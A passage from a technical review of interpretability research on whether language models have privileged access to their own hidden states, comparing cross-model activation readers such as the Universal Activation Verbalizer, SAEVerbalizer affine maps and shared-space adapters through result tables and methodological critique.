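They also object that introspection requires *second-order computation*, which means that some state in the model has to represent something about another of its states. Using hidden states isn't enough, because every layer of a language model takes them as input. A model that classifies the sentiment of a review uses its own hidden states, and nobody calls that introspection. In the untrained baseline from the study of Llama 3.1 8B, the inspection prompt is a question about the meaning of "the word", with the vector in the word's place. The model can treat the vector as an unusual word and define it. The task doesn't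 require it to identify the vector as part of its own processing, or even to represent where the vector came from.

Singh and colleagues also show that a test can easily seem to require access to hidden states when it doesn't. In an earlier study, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states, and the model learned from examples to predict the groups. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the word vectors that enter the first layer, and it predicted the groups at least as well. The patching task has the same weakness, since the reader models do most of it without the inserted vector.

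One possible reply from Belinda Li and colleagues is that their hypothesis claims only a same-model advantage, which an architectural cause doesn't make false. They themselves cite aligned activations as a reason for the advantage. This reply works, but in making it they give up any claim to an ability that would remain after the models' activations were aligned.

Input ablation offers a better reply, because there is no vector to align. Singh and colleagues have an answer to this too, in their discussion of self-simulation and an earlier experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, in which models learned to predict their own behaviour. They accept that self-simulation gives a model privileged access, since an outside observer can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt, but they deny that it is second-order. So the two sides may agree on the facts of the hint task and differ mainly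 on what to call them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar middle position. It accepts that models are better at modelling themselves, which it attributes to their access to their own learned abstractions, but finds no proof that they are aware of their own processing.

Newer evidence from *Introspective Coupling* (2026) goes a little further. Training a model to explain its behaviour also changes that behaviour slightly, so the explanations in its training data gradually go out of date. The paper reports that the trained model describes its new behaviour better than the old behaviour it was trained to explain. Memorising the training explanations can't produce this result, so its explanations must depend on how the model works now. But self-simulation would produce the same result.

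Song and colleagues define privileged access as requiring a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The Llama 3.1 8B reader's success doesn't meet that standard, because Llama's weights are public and anyone can fine-tune a copy to read the original, as the researchers did. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) starts from the philosophical idea that people know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. The human equivalent of the Llama reader would be a second brain grown from a copy of the first and trained to read the original, and it's not obvious that this would count as knowing one's own mind.

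*Understanding AI from the Inside*, which Belinda Li also co-wrote, states the hypothesis differently. It says a model has privileged access if it can reach internal information that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour alone. Under this definition, another model that reads the hidden states through a good map would not be a counterexample, because it isn't limited to behaviour. The review concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

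The architectural objection also implies predictions that this study did not test. If coordinates fully explain Llama 3.1 8B's advantage, the model should lose it when it receives its own directions through a random projection, under the same LoRA training as the 70B model. Qwen should catch up if it starts from a map fitted between layers of similar depth, provided separate tests show that the map is good. If Qwen still trailed by close to 29 points on full hidden states, architecture alone would not explain the gap.

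## One reader for several source models: the Universal Activation Verbalizer and related adapters

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (UAV, 2026) puts a large trained adapter between the source model and the reader. With it, the smaller Qwen3 4B nearly matches Llama 3.1 8B at answering questions from Llama's hidden states. We would expect this result if Qwen had earlier read Llama's states badly because it started without a good map between the two models. UAV is universal only in that one reader model can serve many source models. It still needs a separate adapter for each layer of each source model.

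### From one hidden state to 64 tokens

In the default set-up, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B processes a passage of at most 64 tokens. The researchers save one token's hidden state, a vector of 4,096 numbers, from layer 27 of 32. Qwen3 4B uses vectors of 2,560 numbers, so the adapter has to change the number of dimensions as well as the coordinates.

1. A linear projection turns the state into eight vectors of the reader's width.
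2. The adapter also holds 64 learned query vectors, which are the same for every input. They attend to the eight vectors through two blocks of cross-attention, so each query collects its own mixture of them.
3. The 64 results go into the reader's embedding layer, where word vectors normally go, followed by a question in ordinary text. They are called *soft tokens* because they take the place of words without corresponding to any.

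The design comes from models that handle images, where a similar adapter passes a picture to a language model.

Training has two stages. In stage 1, the reader stays frozen and the adapter learns to make it write out the source's text. For the state $h_i$ of token $i$, the adapter $A$ minimises

$$-\frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i} \log p\,(t_j \mid A(h_i),\, t_{<j})$$

where $t_0, \ldots, t_i$ are the tokens up to and including that one. About 357,000 passages go into this stage, from Wikipedia, news, scientific abstracts, tweets and requests to chatbots.

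In stage 2, the researchers train the adapter further, together with LoRA weights in the reader, on about 950,000 questions. Another model, Qwen3 14B, wrote the questions and their answers from the passages. Questions about Wikipedia passages ask for single facts and refer only to "this person" or "this place" to avoid revealing the name. Questions about the other passages ask about features such as topic, tone and intent, or ask for a one-sentence summary. Skipping stage 1 made the results consistently worse.

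*Adapter-only transfer* reduces the training needed for the next source model. The researchers freeze the reader, including the LoRA weights it learned with one source, and train only a new adapter from scratch. If what the reader learned applies only to the first source's states, it should perform poorly on the second's.

### Llama's states with a Llama reader and a Qwen reader

The test set has 1,500 questions: 700 on facts, 593 on comprehension (which the paper groups under classification) and 207 asking for the gist. ROUGE-L, also used in the first Patchscopes experiments, measures word overlap. BERTScore compares embeddings of the words, so it gives some credit for paraphrases.

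| Source | Reader and method | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, UAV | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B, UAV | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B, UAV, LoRA from Qwen's states | 0.257 | 0.346 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, LatentQA | 0.285 | 0.370 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, Activation Oracle | 0.273 | 0.362 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes | 0.071 | −0.147 |
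| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, SelfIE | 0.066 | −0.136 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B, UAV | 0.254 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B, UAV, LoRA from Llama's states | 0.260 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B, LatentQA | 0.235 | 0.327 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B, Activation Oracle | 0.198 | 0.234 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B, Patchscopes | 0.065 | −0.190 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B, SelfIE | 0.064 | −0.199 |

Training the reader matters far more here than which model's states it reads. A model reading its own states without this training scores about 0.065, while a trained reader from another family scores 0.274. Some of that difference probably comes from style, since the trained readers were trained on hundreds of thousands of answers phrased like the reference answers.

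With Llama's states, the Llama reader leads the Qwen reader by 0.012 on ROUGE-L, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.022 from resampling the test questions. On BERTScore the lead is 0.010, and the interval just reaches zero. For Gemma 3 4B, the lead over the Qwen reader is 0.004 on ROUGE-L (−0.006 to 0.015), but on BERTScore the Qwen reader leads by 0.004. These intervals don't account for variation between training runs, but five runs with different seeds ended with almost identical losses.

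Llama's ROUGE-L lead comes entirely from the fact questions, where it scores 0.295 to Qwen's 0.265. Qwen is slightly ahead on classification (0.289 to 0.286) and gist (0.270 to 0.264). The researchers suggest that small alignment errors matter most when the answer is a specific name or date. That fits the earlier example in which Ministral, reading Llama's states, identified that a passage was about a dish but placed paella in Japan.

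Qwen3 4B is the reader in both Qwen rows. It scored 0.260 at reading Qwen's states when its LoRA was trained on another model's states, and 0.254 when it was trained on Qwen's own. The comparison therefore tests how reusable the tuning is, not whether a reader from another family can beat Qwen at reading Qwen's states. According to an appendix, the original Qwen self-reading run, apparently the one behind the 0.254, also used an older recipe with a smaller LoRA. In the tests of adapter design, set-ups with the smaller LoRA scored 0.267 to 0.278 on word overlap and the one with the larger LoRA scored 0.284, so the recipe alone could explain a difference of 0.006. The paper gives no interval for this pair.

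In the other direction, the reader tuned on Qwen's states lost more with a new adapter for Llama's states, scoring 0.257 compared with 0.274 after full training. If its LoRA came from the same older run, it may have had the same disadvantage.

The comparison lacks a Llama reader for Qwen's states. As with Vicuna, it covers only three of the four pairings of reader and source model, so it doesn't cancel out differences in the two readers' general skill.

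### A bigger reader closes most of the gap

The Llama reader has 8 billion parameters and the Qwen reader has 4 billion, which complicates any comparison between them, but the team also tried other sizes of Qwen3 on Llama's hidden states.

| Reader of Llama 3.1 8B's states | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
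| Qwen3 14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.286 | 0.379 |

(The paper's prose describes the 8B Qwen as worse than the 4B one on every measure of the generated text. Its own table has the 8B ahead on three of the four.)

At equal size, the ROUGE-L gap shrinks from 0.012 to 0.003, though on BERTScore it stays at 0.011. The 14B Qwen beats Llama at reading Llama's states on both. **Whatever same-model advantage exists on these questions is worth less than the step from an 8B to a 14B reader.**

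In the study of privileged access, by contrast, Qwen3 8B trailed Llama 3.1 8B by 29 points on full hidden states. The tasks differ, so the scores can't be compared directly. But that Qwen reader had no fitted map and had trained only on single directions, while the UAV readers train on full hidden states from the start. The UAV result suggests that the 29-point gap much more likely reflects how the reader was trained than a limit on what Qwen can read.

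The score also depends on the source model. With Qwen3 4B as the reader, ROUGE-L is 0.266 for Gemma 3 4B's states, 0.269 for Gemma 3 12B's, 0.299 for those of 01.AI's Yi-1.5 34B, and 0.254 for Qwen's own, with the older recipe included. Qwen therefore scores highest on another model's states, probably because the larger model's states hold more of the passage or hold it in a form that is easier to extract. A small reader also needs less compute. For Gemma 3 12B, using the 4B Qwen instead of Gemma itself cut the second stage from 26.5 to 11.6 GPU-hours per pass through the data.

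### What the adapter and the tuned reader contribute

To see what each part contributed, the team tested the reader with parts removed. The plain Qwen reader did poorly without any hidden state, especially on facts, and adding soft tokens from a randomly initialised adapter didn't help. The stage 1 adapter with an untuned reader did modestly better. With the tuned LoRA but no hidden state, the reader did much better on classification but remained weak on facts and gist, where only the complete system did well.

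A good part of the classification score comes from knowing the usual answers to such questions, which either reader can learn without using Llama's hidden states. This narrows the gap between the two readers' scores. Llama is ahead on the fact questions, which depend most on the hidden state, by about a tenth of its score.

Another experiment bears on the earlier failure of Ministral, which answered almost no factual questions after training on LatentQA's questions about personas and goals. When the team trained a UAV reader on classification and gist only, its BERTScore on facts was 0.143. With fact questions added to the mix it was 0.361, starting from the same stage 1 adapter. A reader can evidently have an adapter that carries the facts and still fail to report them if nobody trained it to. (Fact questions also want much shorter answers, which may account for some of the difference.)

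Both readers are still often wrong. The team had two language models judge 50 answers of each type, apparently from Qwen reading itself, against the source text. On fact questions, 64% to 70% of the answers had roughly the right topic, but only 24% to 30% had roughly the right details. For gist, 8% to 16% had roughly the right topic and 4% to 6% had roughly the right details. One answer turned a passage about Syria moving its forces out of parts of Lebanon into Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp. The answers for a passage about Kim Kardashian's favourite magazine covers and one about college football in Michigan both described someone watching the film *Paper Towns*, which seems to be a default answer when the adapter delivers nothing usable.

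The automatic scores sometimes give credit for wrong answers. For a question about a part of Osaka, the reader answered "the Kita-ku district" when the correct answer was "Nishinari-ku". It still received a ROUGE-L score of 0.333, above the average, because both answers contain "ku". With so many wrong answers, and credit given for some of them, a small real difference between two readers would be hard to detect.

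### Every answer was in the text

The near-tie suggests that self-specific access adds little on these tasks, but it could not have helped much, because Qwen3 14B wrote every reference answer from the passage alone. A reader that recovers the passage can therefore answer without learning anything about how Llama processed it. Stage 1 trains the adapter to recover the passage. Other studies treat this text inversion as a confound to remove.

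Experiments with T5-Base had already shown that an unrelated model can learn text inversion. The UAV result extends this to more model families and a much wider range of questions. It doesn't show whether Llama would have an advantage in reporting something that isn't in the text.

Denamganaï sorts the claims in a description of a hidden state by whether they are about the input, the hidden state itself, or the whole computation, such as what the model plans or intends. The transcript is enough to settle claims about the input. A monitor that reads hidden states can outperform one that reads the transcript, but only on claims the transcript doesn't settle. All of UAV's questions are about the input. Self-specific access, if it exists, would more plausibly show up in claims about plans or confidence.

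Knowledge overlap is also hard to rule out for individual answers. In one passage, Senator Strom Thurmond easily won the Democratic primary in 1960. When asked for the person's party, the reader answered "Republican". Thurmond became a Republican in 1964, so a reader that had recovered his name and answered from memory would make this mistake. This is only one example, and the reader may have guessed between two parties.

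A better experiment would build on the Taboo tests. A researcher could train a UAV adapter on a parent model, then use it on fine-tuned copies that have different secret words but receive the same text. If the Qwen reader produced the right word for each copy, it would be getting information from the activations that it couldn't get by reconstructing the input text. Repeating the test with a Llama reader and its own adapter would show whether it helps for the reader to be the same model as the parent.

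### An adapter as large as a layer of the source model

UAV's adapter is far larger than the earlier maps, with about 241 million parameters for the Qwen3 4B reader. A plain affine map from 4,096 to 2,560 numbers would have 10.5 million, and the map from Vicuna 7B to Vicuna 13B had 21 million. The adapter is slightly larger than a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 218 million parameters, and than the whole of T5-Base, which has about 220 million and learned to reconstruct passages on its own.

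An adapter of that size could do much of the work of interpreting the hidden states and pass the reader something close to finished text. The score rises from 0.239 to 0.296 as the reader grows, which suggests that the reader still does some of the interpreting. But a wider reader also gets a larger adapter, and some of the rise may come only from larger readers writing better.

The Llama reader also got a trained adapter of the same design, which most of the earlier comparisons lacked. That adapter has roughly 537 million parameters, more than twice as many as Qwen3 4B's, because the design scales with the reader's width. Qwen3 8B has the same width as Llama 3.1 8B, so the comparison between those two is the fairest. The near-tie shows that the choice of reader hardly matters when each reader has an adapter with hundreds of millions of parameters plus LoRA training, though it might matter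 more with a 10-million-parameter adapter.

The team's tests of adapter size don't go that low. Among adapters of a simpler design, the smallest had 100 million parameters and a validation loss of 1.683, while one with 860 million reached 1.674 and one with over a billion did worse, at 1.741. These runs also differ in some other settings, so the comparison is rough, but adding parameters improved the loss little or not at all, which makes it plausible that a smaller adapter would be enough. An affine baseline would have taken little compute and been a better test of shared coordinates than any of these adapters. It would need to be tested on new passages, because Pepper and colleagues found that even an affine map can memorise its training examples.

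### One affine map into a 27B reader

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, did use a small map. As in the study of privileged access, they trained readers to describe directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), this time with Google's Gemma 3 models. They gave the reader a fixed prompt and added the direction to its hidden states at the prompt's last four tokens. They trained only the layers after the insertion point, so the coordinates at that point don't change.

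Meng and colleagues then asked whether their best reader, Gemma 3 27B, could describe the features of two smaller models. For each smaller model, a single affine layer, $A(x) = Wx + b$, maps states from layer 7 of Gemma 3 1B or layer 9 of Gemma 3 4B to layer 16 of the 27B model. All three layers are about a quarter of the way through their models. The maps have roughly 6 million and 14 million parameters, respectively. Meng and colleagues fitted them to match the larger model's states, using tens of millions of token pairs from ordinary web text and no descriptions. The models share a tokenizer, so every token has an exact counterpart.

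An SAE direction $v$ isn't a hidden state, so it isn't obvious that a map fitted on states applies to it. Adding $v$ to some state $h$ changes the map's output by

$$A(h + v) - A(h) = Wv$$

The constant $b$ cancels, so the reader receives $Wv$, rescaled to a standard length. The rescaling keeps mapped vectors from being too short.

The score is the percentage of features for which a judge model found that the reader's description agreed with Neuronpedia's. Meng and colleagues kept only features whose Neuronpedia description passed a quality filter. The first and third columns below each cover 1,000 features from the whole dictionary, and the third uses a stricter filter. The second covers 200 features with low index numbers, which tend to have better descriptions.

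| Features from | Reader | Standard filter | Low index, strict filter | Whole dictionary, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 1B | 17.6 | 35.5 | 14.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B with map | 18.2 | 39.0 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 37.6 | 56.0 | 39.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B with map | 32.8 | 49.0 | 32.1 |

The 1B result is safer to interpret as a tie, though Meng and colleagues present it as a gain from the stronger reader. None of the three differences is clearly larger than sampling noise, and they also used the low-index set to choose which version of the map to keep. The 27B reader had trained on 48,000 descriptions and the 1B reader on 24,000. A 1B reader trained on only 12,000 scored 19.6 on the first set, higher than the 27B reader's 18.2. Even a tie shows that an affine map can replace training on the source's own features.

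The 4B result is firmer, at least on the two large sets, where the native reader leads by about 5 and 7 points with a much smaller model and half the training data. The bigger reader didn't overcome the advantage of using the same model as both source and reader. Similarly, the 70B Llama reader with a fitted projection fell slightly short of the 8B model at reading the 8B model's directions.

Self-specific access could produce this, but an inaccurate map seems more likely. Least squares fits the map mainly to typical hidden states. A feature that is active on few tokens contributes little to the fitting error, so the map can distort its direction and still fit well overall, as probably happened to the Greek steering vector between two Gemma 2 models. Meng and colleagues tracked how well the maps fitted but don't report the values. A simple test would be to map the 4B model's directions into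 the 27B model's space and back, then have the native 4B reader describe them. If its score dropped by a similar amount, the loss would come from the maps.

### Qwen's features described by Gemma's verbalizer

Meng's maps only connect models in the same family. In 2026, an independent researcher tried mapping between families in a small experiment posted to a forum, using the published natural language autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 27B. The researcher mapped 45 SAE directions from Qwen into Gemma's space, had Gemma's verbalizer describe them, and compared its descriptions with those Qwen's own verbalizer gave for the same directions. Neither verbalizer had further training.

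The lift is the similarity between the two descriptions of a feature, minus the average similarity to Qwen's descriptions of the other features. The subtraction is needed because all such descriptions sound alike. The lift was 0.163, with a 95% interval from 0.118 to 0.207. It rose to 0.209 when the researcher mixed in Gemma's average hidden state to make the inserted vector more like those the verbalizer was trained on. Pepper's fixed added vector helps in the same way.

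So something specific to each feature gets across. But the features came from deliberately different subjects, such as war, music and medicine, so getting the broad subject right is enough to beat the others. In one case, Gemma described a feature for food and recipes as one about mushrooms, and someone with only that description would have had no reason to doubt it.

The map had little chance of doing better. The researcher fitted it with ridge regression on 800 sentences, using one averaged hidden state for each. Ridge regression can only respond to directions in the span of its training examples, which here covers at most 800 of the 3,584 dimensions in Qwen's states. The map discards any part of a feature outside that span. The fit on held-out sentences looked good, with a cosine of 0.868, but averaged states from any two sentences tend to point in similar directions, so interpreting that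 score would require a shuffled baseline.

### A shared space that new models can join

Each of these maps connects one source to one reader. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, instead connect every model to a common space of 3,072 dimensions. Model $m$ has an encoder $E_m$ into that space and a decoder $D_m$ out of it, so a state travels from model $m$ to model $n$ as

$$\tilde{h}_{n} = D_n(E_m(h_m))$$

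The model-specific part of each encoder and decoder is linear, after a fixed normalisation. The rest consists of two small nonlinear networks shared by all models. For a model with 4,096-dimensional states, the linear part has about 12.6 million parameters in each direction, a twentieth as many as UAV's adapter.

Kim and colleagues trained the shared space on four models from different developers: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B. They then froze the space and added a fifth model, OLMo 2 7B, by training only the linear parts specific to OLMo on unlabelled text. Given a state from one model, the nearest of 3,600 states from another model belonged to the same text at least 99.6% of the time, including for OLMo. The rate was 61% to 79% on unfamiliar kinds of text, where many items were close in meaning. Simple classifiers trained on the first four models' states in the shared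 space worked almost as well on OLMo, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.959 against 0.966. They also report that a natural language autoencoder made for a different model can describe the translated states.

This looks like strong support for shared coordinates, but the researchers had screened the models for it. Before training, they fitted a linear map from each candidate to Llama 3.2 3B and kept a model only if the map picked the right text out of 4,096 more than half the time. The models they kept all scored at least 90%, and the ones they dropped scored 5% or less. Gradual differences in training would be unlikely to produce such a clean split, so the dropped models may have had a technical incompatibility rather than a truly different way of representing text. Either way, the success rate here doesn't apply to arbitrary pairs of models.

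The receiving model may also be unable to use a closely matched state. Zhang and Xin tried without success to transfer states between two Pythia models. The larger model's outputs contained the right answer 8.8% of the time when they inserted nothing, and equally often when they removed its own state and put it back. Replacing that state with the mapped one reduced the figure to 0.3%, and correcting the mapped state's length raised it only to 0.8%. The task was unlikely to show a benefit, since giving the model the information as ordinary text didn't help either (8.3%), but the mapped state still lowered accuracy. The larger Pythia model had no training in using inserted states, whereas the readers in UAV and SAEVerbalizer were trained on tens of thousands of them or more.
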